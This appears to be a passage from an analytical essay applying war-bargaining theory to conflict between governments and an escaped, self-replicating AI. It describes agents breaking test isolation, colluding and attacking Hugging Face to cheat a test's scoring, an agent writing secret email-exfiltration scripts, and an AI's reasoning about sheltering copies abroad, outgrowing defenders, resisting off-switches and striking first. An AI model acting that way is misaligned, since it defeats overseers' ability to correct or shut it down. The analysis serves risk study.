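Even an AI that kept its copies under control could put some of them in a country that wouldn't remove them. More than half of the rebel groups that the political scientist Idean Salehyan studied in *Rebels without Borders* (2009) had likewise used territory outside the state they were fighting. Borders restrain armies more than rebels, because an army that crosses one risks a war with the neighbouring state. Some neighbours shelter rebels to weaken a rival, while others are too weak to expel them. Civil wars tend to last longer when rebels have bases abroad. Salehyan has also found that these bases make armed disputes between the two states more likely.

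An AI could shelter in any country with suitable computers and an internet connection, not only a neighbouring one. A government might shelter it in return for useful work, to hurt a rival, or from fear of what the AI would do if attacked. Other governments might shelter it without knowing, or be unable to find all the copies on their territory.

A sanctuary, meaning a country that other states wouldn't attack, would limit the damage they could threaten. If 30% of the AI's computing power were there, even an attack that destroyed all the rest would leave it with that 30%. The threat would also give the AI a reason to move more copies there in advance.

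Attacks by one state could undermine another state's bargain. Suppose France agreed to leave an AI alone if it didn't disrupt French networks, while the United States tried to destroy the AI. France's promise would give the AI only limited safety, so it would have less to lose by breaking the agreement. If the AI retaliated against the United States, it might damage networks that France also used. The American government would probably also press France to join the attack.

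States that offered an AI shelter might gain less than they expected, because the AI could play willing hosts against one another, like the competing suppliers in Mohseni's model. Hosts could avoid this by agreeing on common terms, but a state that wanted to use the AI against its rivals would have little reason to join the agreement.

A host can also make an AI easier to deal with, because a government has territory, trade and leaders that other states can threaten. In 1998 Turkey threatened Syria with war for sheltering Öcalan. Syria forced him to leave that October, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya four months later. A host can also push a group towards a settlement. Robert Mugabe's forces relied on bases in Mozambique during the war in Rhodesia, and Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, pressed him to accept the peace agreement of 1979. Other states could use a host's influence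 in the same way only if the host could shut down or restrain the AI on its territory.

A host with nuclear weapons would be much harder to threaten. Participants in all four of RAND's exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and wanted a private channel for this before any crisis. But if China had launched the cyberattack itself, they thought the United States would need to respond forcefully and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They considered cooperation and a forceful response mutually exclusive. An attack from computers in China could look much the same in both cases, and the United States might have to choose before it knew who was responsible.

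## Would an AI left running keep getting stronger?

A threat that deters an AI running on a few hundred computers might not deter one running on a million. Some armed groups have also grown extremely fast, though people usually expect them to be steadier than an AI.

### How the Islamic State grew and shrank

John Brennan, then director of the CIA, said in 2015 that the group that became the Islamic State had shrunk to perhaps 700 members while American troops were in Iraq. The troops left in December 2011. The group expanded into Syria's civil war in 2013, seized the Iraqi city of Fallujah in January 2014 and captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, that June. In September 2014 the CIA estimated that it had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters.

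If both figures are right, the group doubled in size every six or seven months for almost three years. The real rate is uncertain. The lower figure may cover only committed members, while the higher one probably includes local allies and people who had little choice about joining. The CIA had previously estimated about 10,000 members, and it attributed the increase partly to better intelligence.

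Victories brought the Islamic State recruits, money and weapons, which made further victories easier. Iraq's prime minister later said the army had lost 2,300 Humvees in Mosul alone. Syria's government concentrated on other rebels for much of this period, which gave the group more room to grow.

By late 2014 the group held more than 100,000 square kilometres, with over 11 million inhabitants, but further growth was becoming harder. It had expanded fastest in Sunni Arab areas where many people distrusted the governments in Baghdad and Damascus, and it met much stronger resistance from Kurds and Shia. The money it stole from Mosul's banks was a one-time gain. Its income from taxes and oil fell as it lost territory, and researchers at King's College London estimated its yearly revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 but no more than $870 million in 2016. In April 2016 an American general said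 that the flow of foreign recruits had fallen from as many as 2,000 a month to about 200.

An American-led coalition had been bombing the Islamic State since August 2014, while Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces fought it on the ground. The group lost Mosul in July 2017, its Syrian capital, Raqqa, that October, and its last village in Syria in March 2019. United Nations monitors have more recently estimated that it has between 1,500 and 3,000 fighters in Iraq and Syria.

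A shortage of willing recruits and friendly territory may have slowed the Islamic State, but it shrank because several armies attacked it. Its history is therefore poor evidence that a group left alone would stop growing at a tolerable size. It does show that an armed group can go from being a minor problem to fighting a major war within three years, so rapid growth is not unique to AI.

### Copies, computers and better models

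An AI could become stronger by running more copies, getting more computing power or using a better model. More copies can do more things at once, but only if they have machines to run on. A thousand copies sharing ten processors would get no more done than ten copies. More computing power lets an AI run more copies or spend longer on a hard problem. A better model might solve problems that an older one couldn't solve in a reasonable time, but someone has to train it first.

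An AI's choice of model also affects where it can spread. Small models can run on cheap, poorly protected hardware. The largest need servers with several expensive processors, and may not fit on a single server. An escaped AI might therefore have to choose between running many weak copies and running a few strong ones.

The AI would also need continued access to its machines, which it could steal or pay for. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out what an AI would need to support itself. Its expected income would have to cover its spending on computing, tools and failed attempts, and it would have to start new copies faster than people shut old ones down.

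They found little evidence that agents could earn enough to cover their own costs for long. They cite one agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent that earned and spent at those rates would have only about $32 a week left for everything else. In 2025, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in a test based on real freelance work, but agents have improved considerably since then.

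An AI that stole its computing power wouldn't need to earn anything, but it would probably lose machines more often as their owners noticed the theft. Its growth would depend on whether it could take over new machines faster than it lost them.

### When a population of agents can grow by itself

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) study this race with a population model from ecology. They count an agent only if it is running and can help add others, so a copied file or an idle computer does not count. A new agent could be a copy, a different model on a newly acquired machine, or an existing agent that the group recruits.

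In each interval of time, the agents try to increase their number. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let g be the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing member. Let μ be the share of its agents that the population loses in each interval, for instance because defenders shut them down or their access expires. (Crawley and Tanaka write κ instead of g, but κ already stands for capability in Mohseni's model.) The population then changes in each interval by a proportion of

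gp − μ.

The AI population grows only if p, the chance of success in each interval, is greater than μ/g, where μ is the share of agents lost per interval and g is the number of agents a success adds per existing member. For example, if μ is 0.1 and g is 0.5, p must be above 0.2. If p is 0.15, the population shrinks by 2.5% per interval. If p is 0.3, it grows by 5% per interval and doubles in about 14 intervals.

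If agents work alone, their number doesn't affect p. A thousand agents make ten times as many attempts as a hundred, but also have ten times as many losses. Against the same defences, whether the population grows depends only on how capable each agent is.

Cooperation can make the size of the population important. Crawley and Tanaka treat the task of adding agents as a search through branching sequences of steps, in which each further step multiplies the number of possibilities. If agents divide the search and share what they learn, doubling their number lets them search a fixed distance further. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each such extension solves the same fraction of the cases that had defeated the group until then. So if n agents succeed with probability p₀, N agents succeed with probability

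p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/n)^(−β),

where β measures how much the agents gain from working together.

In the paper's main example, 16 agents succeed with probability 0.1, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4%. If a group needs a 0.2 probability of success to grow, a group of 16 will shrink, but a group of more than about 463 will grow, even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents could wrongly conclude that a group of any size would die out.

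The critical population also depends heavily on how quickly defenders remove agents. The figures below use Crawley and Tanaka's formula with g = 0.5 and the other values from their example.

| Agents lost per interval | Success chance needed for growth | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 16 |
| 7.5% | 0.15 | about 80 |
| 10% | 0.20 | about 460 |
| 15% | 0.30 | about 21,000 |
| 20% | 0.40 | about 1.7 million |

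Tolerating an AI could therefore cause it to grow. A government that leaves an AI alone stops shutting down its copies, although some would still be lost when owners changed passwords or accounts ran out of money. If losses fell from 10% to 5% per interval, a group of 100 agents would go from shrinking by about 2% per interval to growing by about 3%. To prevent this growth, the government would have to keep removing copies beyond the number it had agreed to.

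It couldn't do this alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. The loss rate would depend on thousands of companies that own servers, issue accounts and repair software.

The model's results after an attack are more encouraging. If a government reduced a population of 1,000 copies to ten, the survivors would be far below a critical size of 463 and would gradually disappear as long as the losses continued. Defenders might not need to find every copy, provided they kept looking after most were gone.

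These numbers aren't forecasts. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is close to a threshold. The critical size is extremely sensitive to β. In the example, doubling β would reduce it from 463 to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for agents trying to spread. OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

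Crawley and Tanaka also assume that computers, passwords and other resources never become scarce. But g would probably fall as the agents used up the easiest targets. With a success chance of 0.3, the population would stop growing once g had fallen from 0.5 to about 0.33. A larger population might also be easier to detect, which would increase its losses, and agents might spend so much time communicating that extra members added little. The assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size also favors large groups. A break-in that made room for 50 more agents would enlarge a group of 100 by half, but a group of 10,000 by only 0.5%.

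### What AI systems have done so far

The evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves has changed quickly. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, which tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI models could copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable test computers without human help.

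Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed with a study on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models struggled to complete the whole replication process, though more capable ones managed it in simplified tests. Anthropic warned that small models might be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. It expected them to spread slowly and rely on poorly secured devices, but thought they would be hard to stop because they would have no central off switch.

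All of these results come from tests. The best-documented case of AI agents forming a large group and attacking real systems is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking ability, and each was supposed to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks.

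More than 50 agents joined the group within a few hours of the first message, and others joined as OpenAI launched new batches. METR's investigators believe the group achieved several things that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. This supports the idea that cooperation can increase a group's abilities. But the agents also coordinated badly at times and got into conflicts, and they had not found a general way to cheat by 13 July, when the period METR studied ended.

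OpenAI had already tried to stop some of this behaviour. According to its technical report, an alert on 27 June led staff to find agents exchanging messages, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July the company shut down a software service that agents had compromised, then fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to send messages through a similar service.

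The attack on Hugging Face ended partly because the agents stopped running. METR found that many runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, and that activity then fell sharply. Investigators don't know why so many ended together. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. It later closed the routes the agents had used to run code on its machines, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

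OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and began containment the next day. By then the agents had compromised more of its own systems. According to Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell later said that the agents had taken control of a large part of the company's computing infrastructure.

The incident was a serious failure of control, but the agents did not become independent. OpenAI had launched them on computers it provided, and they expanded their group largely by recruiting one another. An escaped AI would have to find its own machines and restart its own copies. The agents were also trying to pass a test rather than survive, so nobody can tell from their behaviour how long they would have lasted if they had been trying to survive. Sourbut uses the incident as his main example of breaking in and breaking out, not of full escape.

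The incidents reported in November weren't clearly full escapes either. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. After disruptions that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator, the homeland security secretary passed on speculation that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations instead pointed to ordinary technical faults, such as a software bug and a network capacity problem.

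A report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, draws a distinction similar to Sourbut's. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, Hayum separates the "persistent" agents behind the incidents of 2026 from "sovereign" ones, which would acquire computing power, copy themselves and resist shutdown. An agent might become sovereign because someone told it to survive, because its task never ended, or because it concluded that continuing to run was the best way to finish the task. Hayum also warns that such agents might train more capable successors. If they could, they would no longer be limited to the abilities they had when they escaped.

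### Growing while falling behind

In 2024, before most of this evidence existed, METR analyzed whether escaped AIs could grow into large populations, which it called rogue replication. It found no decisive barrier to their becoming the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers, if they could make money from cybercrime and use it to obtain processors. An AI that grew this much could still become weaker relative to the governments and companies opposing it, because they would have new AI systems too.

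An escaped AI would probably find it much harder to train a successor than to copy itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains a new model with 100,000 processors in 100 days. An AI with 5,000 processors would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, even if it used them for nothing else. A developer that released a new model every six months would have released about eleven by then. The AI would probably take even longer if its processors were scattered around the world, because processors that train a large model together have to exchange a lot of data.

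The AI might be able to get stronger without training a successor from scratch. It could adjust its existing model with far less computing power, give that model better tools, or download a newer model that a developer had released publicly. The newer model would let it benefit from research it couldn't do itself, but might not share the AI's goals. The AI would then face its own version of the alignment problem, and might prefer to remain less capable or to use the new model only for limited jobs.

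The government's chance of winning a fight against an escaped AI could rise even while the AI was growing stronger. Suppose the AI's capability doubles each year while that of the supervised systems defending computer networks quadruples. After two years, the AI would be four times as capable as when it escaped and the defenders sixteen times as capable, so the AI's strength relative to theirs would have fallen to a quarter of what it was.

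An AI that fell behind newer systems would not necessarily become less dangerous. Its chance of surviving an attack depends largely on how it compares with the defenders, but some of the damage it could do depends on its own abilities. If it had learned to help someone make a biological weapon, it would still have that knowledge after a better system appeared. Better defences help only where people install them, so a hospital with old software might remain vulnerable for years.

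Defenders must also be able to use their better systems. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it found that safeguards on commercial AI models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, so it instead used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, so this problem may be fairly easy to fix. It is harder to be sure that supervised systems will remain reliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supervised systems, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI prototype.

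Forecasts of how strong such agents could become also differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm than the one in July could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In an October study, his company said it expected self-replicating AI to spread slowly. The two views are compatible because Amodei was describing a large group of advanced agents, while the study focused on small models. But a swarm that began on a developer's servers would need somewhere else to run its large models once the developer shut it out, and Amodei's estimate is not evidence that it could find enough suitable machines.

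Slower AI development, which Amodei also called for, would give developers more time to prevent escapes and make their own systems reliable. But an AI that had already escaped would not have to slow down. If the defenders in the earlier example stopped improving for a year while the AI still doubled its capability, the AI's relative strength would double instead of falling by half.

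## Why does a shift in power break a bargain?

An escaped AI might grow stronger or weaker relative to the people trying to contain it. Either change can break an agreement that suits both sides today, because the side that expects to be weaker later may do better by fighting now. An attack made for this reason is called a preventive attack. It can happen even when both sides would prefer some deal to war, because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later, which is known as a commitment problem.

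### A promise the AI would have no reason to keep

Fearon showed that a commitment problem can cause a war even when the two sides agree about how strong each of them is and understand each other's aims perfectly. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell calculated the most that the side growing stronger can credibly offer to prevent war. It can give up everything in the current round of bargaining. In later rounds, it won't accept less than it could get by fighting with its new strength, so it can credibly promise only the rest.

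Suppose the prize in each round is worth 1. Let W be what the declining side can expect from fighting now, R the total value of all the later rounds, and F what the rising side could get by fighting once it is stronger. The declining side attacks if

W > 1 + R − F.

Suppose a state and an AI both want a stock of computers whose use is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war would decide who has them in both years, and each side would take a one-time loss of 0.1 from fighting it. The state's chance of winning now is 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to it.

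If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 by next year, the AI could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting next year. That would leave at most 0.4 for the state. Even if the AI gave up all of this year's prize, waiting would be worth at most 1.4 to the state, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

This war wastes 0.2, since the state gets 1.5 on average and the AI gets 0.3, when peace would have given them 2 to share. Both would prefer a deal that gave the state everything this year and 0.6 next year, leaving 0.4 for the AI. But next year the AI could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would refuse to settle for 0.4, and the state can foresee this.

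A smaller shift would not break the bargain. If the state's chance of winning will fall only to 0.5, the AI could get just 0.4 by fighting next year, and waiting could be worth 1.6 to the state. The break-even point is a chance of 0.4. Powell's general condition is that the bargain breaks when the shift is larger than the amount peace would save. In the first case, the AI's value from fighting rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while peace saves only 0.2.

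These figures assume that the state gets the best possible terms next year. If the AI could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, the state would get only what fighting was worth to it. A fall to 0.5 would then reduce the value of waiting to 1.4, and the state would attack. The break-even point would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

Fearon makes this harsher assumption about who sets the terms, and his two sides bargain for ever. Each values a prize one round away at γ times the same prize now. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ after the first round, and war costs the declining side c, the declining side attacks when

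γp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − γ)².

If γ is 0.9 and c is 0.1, a state would attack an AI whose chance of winning would otherwise rise from 20% to just over 22%. Most of the prize lies in the future, so a small permanent loss is worse for the state than fighting one war.

A state can have this motive even if it is certain the AI will never attack it. In Fearon's account, the state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. A government might be sure that an AI would leave its power grid alone and still worry about what the AI could demand in five years. The government also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the AI would gain less by growing stronger, but when the time came the government would usually do better to accept those terms.

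Wars caused by the preventive motive alone are harder to find. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk a war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that the motive was enough on its own. The same is probably true of a government dealing with an AI. If the government expected to lose ground, it might not launch an unprovoked attack, but it might respond to a minor violation with much more force than the violation deserved.

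### When the AI is falling behind

An AI that expects to become weaker has the same motive, especially if it cares about the distant future. Suppose there are ten rounds instead of two, and the AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will fall to 0.02 after the first round. Attacking now is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9 to the AI.

If the AI waits, the state could get 0.98 × 9 − 0.1 = 8.72 by fighting over the remaining nine rounds, which leaves at most 0.28 for the AI. Even if the AI also gets the whole of the first round's prize, waiting is worth at most 1.28 to it, so it attacks, although it will probably lose.

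With only two rounds, attacking would be worth 0.3 to the AI and waiting up to 1.12, so it would wait. With seven or more rounds, it would prefer to attack. A long future makes the commitment problem worse because the AI's losses would continue for many rounds, but the state can compensate it in advance only from the current round's prize.

New defences could therefore be dangerous before they are ready. If an escaped AI learned that a government would be much better at finding its copies in six months, it might use its remaining strength while it could. Even if the government meant to keep a promise to leave the AI alone afterwards, its leadership or public opinion could change, and by then it would lose very little by breaking the promise.

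Governments that tolerate armed groups often hope that power will shift in their favor. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) describes a weak government that must promise rebels a large, permanent share of the country's resources to avoid a civil war. If the rebels expect the government to become strong enough to break its promise, they may reject any offer.

Powell's *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (2013) models a government that decides, in each period, how much to offer an armed faction and how quickly to increase its own control. The faction can accept the offer or fight to disrupt the government's efforts. In the model, a government that can weaken the faction always tries to achieve a monopoly of force, so it accommodates the faction only while working toward one.

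If a government would gain little extra from a monopoly of force, it buys the faction off and eliminates it as fast as it peacefully can. If it expects a large gain, such as new investment in a country free of armed groups, it tries to eliminate the faction faster than the faction will accept, and they fight. A government facing an escaped AI might expect a large gain from eliminating it if companies were reluctant to rely on networks the AI could disrupt.

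An AI could also be harder to buy off than a rebel. A rebel commander can retire on the money or take a seat in parliament. An AI that agreed to disappear gradually would have to be offered something that advanced its goal, either while it was still running or after it was gone. This could work for an AI that wanted to finish a particular task, but one with an insatiable goal would be giving up everything it might have achieved later.

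### Bargaining over self-improvement and off-switches

Goldstein thinks shifts in power will be a major cause of conflict with AI, and gives three reasons to expect AI to become much stronger. Language models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power and data. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. And AI systems may increasingly improve their own successors, which could make each improvement arrive faster than the last.

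Goldstein worries most about sudden gains in power. Drawing on the political scientist Jack Levy, he notes that a rapid shift leaves the declining side little time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation. In one of his examples, Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

How sudden the gains look depends partly on how they are measured. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps came from tests that gave no credit for partial success. The same models improved smoothly when they were scored more finely. But war can resemble a test with no partial credit. If an attack has 20 steps that must all work, an AI that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82%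 of the time.

Goldstein is also writing about AI systems in general. If an escaped AI fell behind developers' newer models, his first two reasons would imply that the AI was the declining side.

Goldstein argues that two things humans and an AI would likely bargain over would themselves shift power. One is AI self-improvement. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself, and humans have reason to prevent it. He sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement would shift power somewhat.

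That conclusion seems too strong. In the two-year example, the state could accept a fall in its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, but not below 0.4, so the AI had room to improve. The greater difficulty is that once an AI has improved, it can ask for more from a stronger position.

An AI that let people install an off-switch would be agreeing to become weaker, perhaps all at once. Suppose the switch would reduce its chance of winning a fight from 0.2 to zero. With two rounds, fighting is worth 0.3 to the AI, and the state could give it that much in the first round. With ten rounds, fighting is worth 1.9, but only 1 is available in the first round. The state can't give the AI enough in advance, and the AI has no reason to trust the state to give it the rest later.

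Some off-switches would cause smaller shifts in power. One might cover only half of the AI's machines, or work only after a delay that gave the AI time to finish what it was doing. A switch that needed the agreement of several governments would also be less threatening, since no government could use it alone. Each limit would make the switch easier for the AI to accept but less useful in an emergency.

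A similar problem arose between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press Finland for more. The two countries then fought a war that both would clearly have preferred to avoid. A government might likewise refuse to give an AI another thousand processors, even if it could easily spare them, because of what the AI might ask for once it had them.

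### Fear of a first strike

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish preventive wars from pre-emptive ones, in which one side attacks because it expects the other to attack at any moment. Pre-emption makes sense only if there is an advantage in going first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, and repeated dealings don't help because the victim would be dead and couldn't retaliate.

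The advantage of striking first has to be large to rule out peace altogether. Suppose again that a single prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. If the state would win with probability 0.85 by striking first and 0.75 if the AI struck first, the state needs at least 0.75 of the prize to prefer peace and the AI needs at least 0.15. These shares total 0.9, so both sides can get enough. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.65, the state would need 0.8 and the AI 0.25, which together exceed the whole prize. In general, no division keeps the peace if the gap between the two probabilities is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war.

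Powell shows that the advantage of striking first is another case of shifting power. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives the other side the chance to strike first, which makes that side stronger.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that humans and AI could end up in this position. They think people could stop a determined AI only before it became far more intelligent than humans. People would therefore fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. Both might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

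Rendall and colleagues make this point briefly, in a paper mostly about competition between the United States and China, and they don't model it. Whether either side would gain by striking first depends on the situation. A government that found most of an AI's copies would want to disable them before the AI could move them. An AI that could shut down a government's communications might want to do so before the government coordinated a search. But an AI protected mainly by being hard to find would become easier to find if it attacked, because the attack would leave traces and bring more people into the search.

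Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in this advantage, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage is more likely to make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

One such problem is suspicion about motives. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, each side believes there is a small chance that the other will attack no matter what. Those with the least to lose from a war therefore attack first, to be safe. That makes an attack more likely, which frightens those with somewhat more to lose, and under some conditions everyone attacks. People would have particular reason to suspect an AI's motives, because they know so little about its goals. They may also have less time to check whether an alarm is false, since an AI could act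 in seconds and a government might need days to decide.

Suspicion can also make both sides believe they are losing ground. If they agreed about the future, only one could expect to lose power relative to the other. But a government might expect the AI to find more machines every month, while the AI expected the government's defences to improve. At least one of them would be wrong, but each would have a reason to attack before it grew weaker.

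Ignorance could also help to keep the peace for a while. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states may not launch preventive wars over AI because policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that didn't believe an escaped AI could grow would see little reason to attack it, whether or not the government was right.

### When a shift doesn't lead to war

The damage a war would do is the simplest limit on preventive attacks. In the earlier examples, this damage was a one-off loss, which matters less the longer the future is. Powell also considers a war that permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides are patient, the declining side attacks only when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d).

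| Share of the prize that war destroys for good | Fall in the chance of winning needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

If fighting an AI would permanently destroy half of what the two sides were fighting over, neither would attack to prevent a shift in power, however large. A few weeks without a payments network would be closer to a one-time loss and would discourage an attack much less. To deter an attacker, the damage also has to affect something the attacker values.

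A preventive attack is also less attractive if victory might not last. In the two-year example, the state attacked because winning gave it the computers in both years. Suppose a defeated AI has a one in four chance of returning from hidden copies. If it returns, the state has to accept 0.4 of the second year's prize, the same share it would have had without a war. Fighting is now worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) − 0.1 = 1.38, slightly less than the 1.4 the state could get by waiting. An AI that is very hard to eradicate may therefore face less danger of preventive attack, even though it has more chance to grow.

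Slow shifts in power are generally safer than fast ones. Suppose a state and an AI are dividing a benefit worth 1 in each of ten rounds. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining benefits, and each side loses 0.1 once. The state has a 0.8 chance of winning now, so attacking at once is worth 7.9 to it. If its chance will drop to 0.53 in the second round and stay there, the AI could get 4.13 by fighting then. Waiting would leave the state with at most 5.87 of the total 10, so it attacks.

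If the same fall is spread evenly over the ten rounds, at 3 percentage points a round, the AI gains strength so slowly that much of the prize is gone before it becomes strong. The most it could get by fighting later is 1.98, if it fights in the third round. Waiting could then be worth up to 8.02 to the state, which is enough to keep the peace.

But even a gradual shift can make a preventive attack worthwhile, if the state's power declines enough over the period the two sides care about. If the AI gained 5 points a round, it could get 2.35 by fighting in the fourth round. Waiting would then be worth at most 7.65 to the state, so the state would attack immediately.

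A shift in power need not lead to war when it comes from the concessions themselves. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that divide territory repeatedly, where each piece of territory makes its owner stronger. He found that the weaker state gives in rather than fights, even though the first concession leads to many others, provided that a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state demands just little enough each time that giving in is as good for the weaker state as fighting.

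Computing power seems to fit this model well, since a government could concede it a few processors at a time. But the two sides can avoid war without reaching a stable arrangement. In Fearon's model, if extra territory greatly changes the odds of winning a war, the weaker state gradually loses all or nearly all of what it has without ever finding it worthwhile to fight. If the effect is small, the two sides settle at a rough balance. Repeated small concessions to an AI could lead to either result, and nobody knows how strongly processors affect the odds.

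The result also has several conditions:

- The odds must change smoothly. If one more concession would give an AI a sudden advantage, such as enough processors in one place to train a successor, the state may fight to prevent it. In Powell's version, where war destroys part of the prize for good, the jump has to be fairly large.
- The two sides must value the future equally, as Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out. An AI that expected to run for centuries and a government facing an election in two years probably wouldn't.
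- The AI must grow only because of what the state concedes. If it is also stealing machines or getting better at using the ones it has, the state can't control the pace by conceding less.

An AI might be able to choose whether to become more powerful. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power between states come from decisions to build up military power. Because a build-up is a choice, the threat of preventive war deters it when the other side can see it, and peace holds. When a build-up can be hidden, a state may be tempted to try one, and its opponent may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

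Even a weak suspicion that the AI is growing can lead the state to attack. Suppose that in the two-year example the sides always divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. If the AI isn't growing, the state gets 0.8 each year, or 1.6 in total. If the AI is secretly growing, the state gets 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year, or 1.1 in total. Attacking is worth 1.5, so the state attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the AI is growing. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit an AI that had kept its side of the bargain.

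This would get worse if the state lost less by fighting. If it lost only 0.05, it would attack at a suspicion of more than 10%. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against opponents that aren't arming. Better tools for destroying an escaped AI could therefore make tolerance less stable, unless they came with better ways to see what the AI was doing.

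Powell notes that even when the balance of power never changes, a state may prefer war if deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Over ten rounds, a state with a constant 0.8 chance of winning could get up to 8.1 from peace and 7.9 from war. If watching the AI and removing its extra copies reduced the state's payoff by more than 0.02 a round, war would be the better choice.

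### Putting a limit on strength

If one side's growing power makes a bargain fail, the two sides could bargain over that growth. Fearon suggested this in 1995, noting that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength to avoid being attacked. Chadefaux later proved a version of the idea in a two-period model. A large enough shift in power causes a war in the model if the two sides can divide only the prize, but if they can also divide the resources that determine who would win, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large the shift would otherwise have been.

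A cap on the AI's chance of winning could keep the bargain from breaking down in the two-year example. Without a cap, that chance would rise from 0.2 to 0.7, so the state attacks at once and the AI can expect only 0.3. If the AI accepts a cap of 0.55, it could get 0.45 by fighting next year, and the state could get up to 1.55 by waiting. Both do better than they would in an immediate war. An AI that understood this would therefore have its own reason to accept the cap, even if it didn't care about people.

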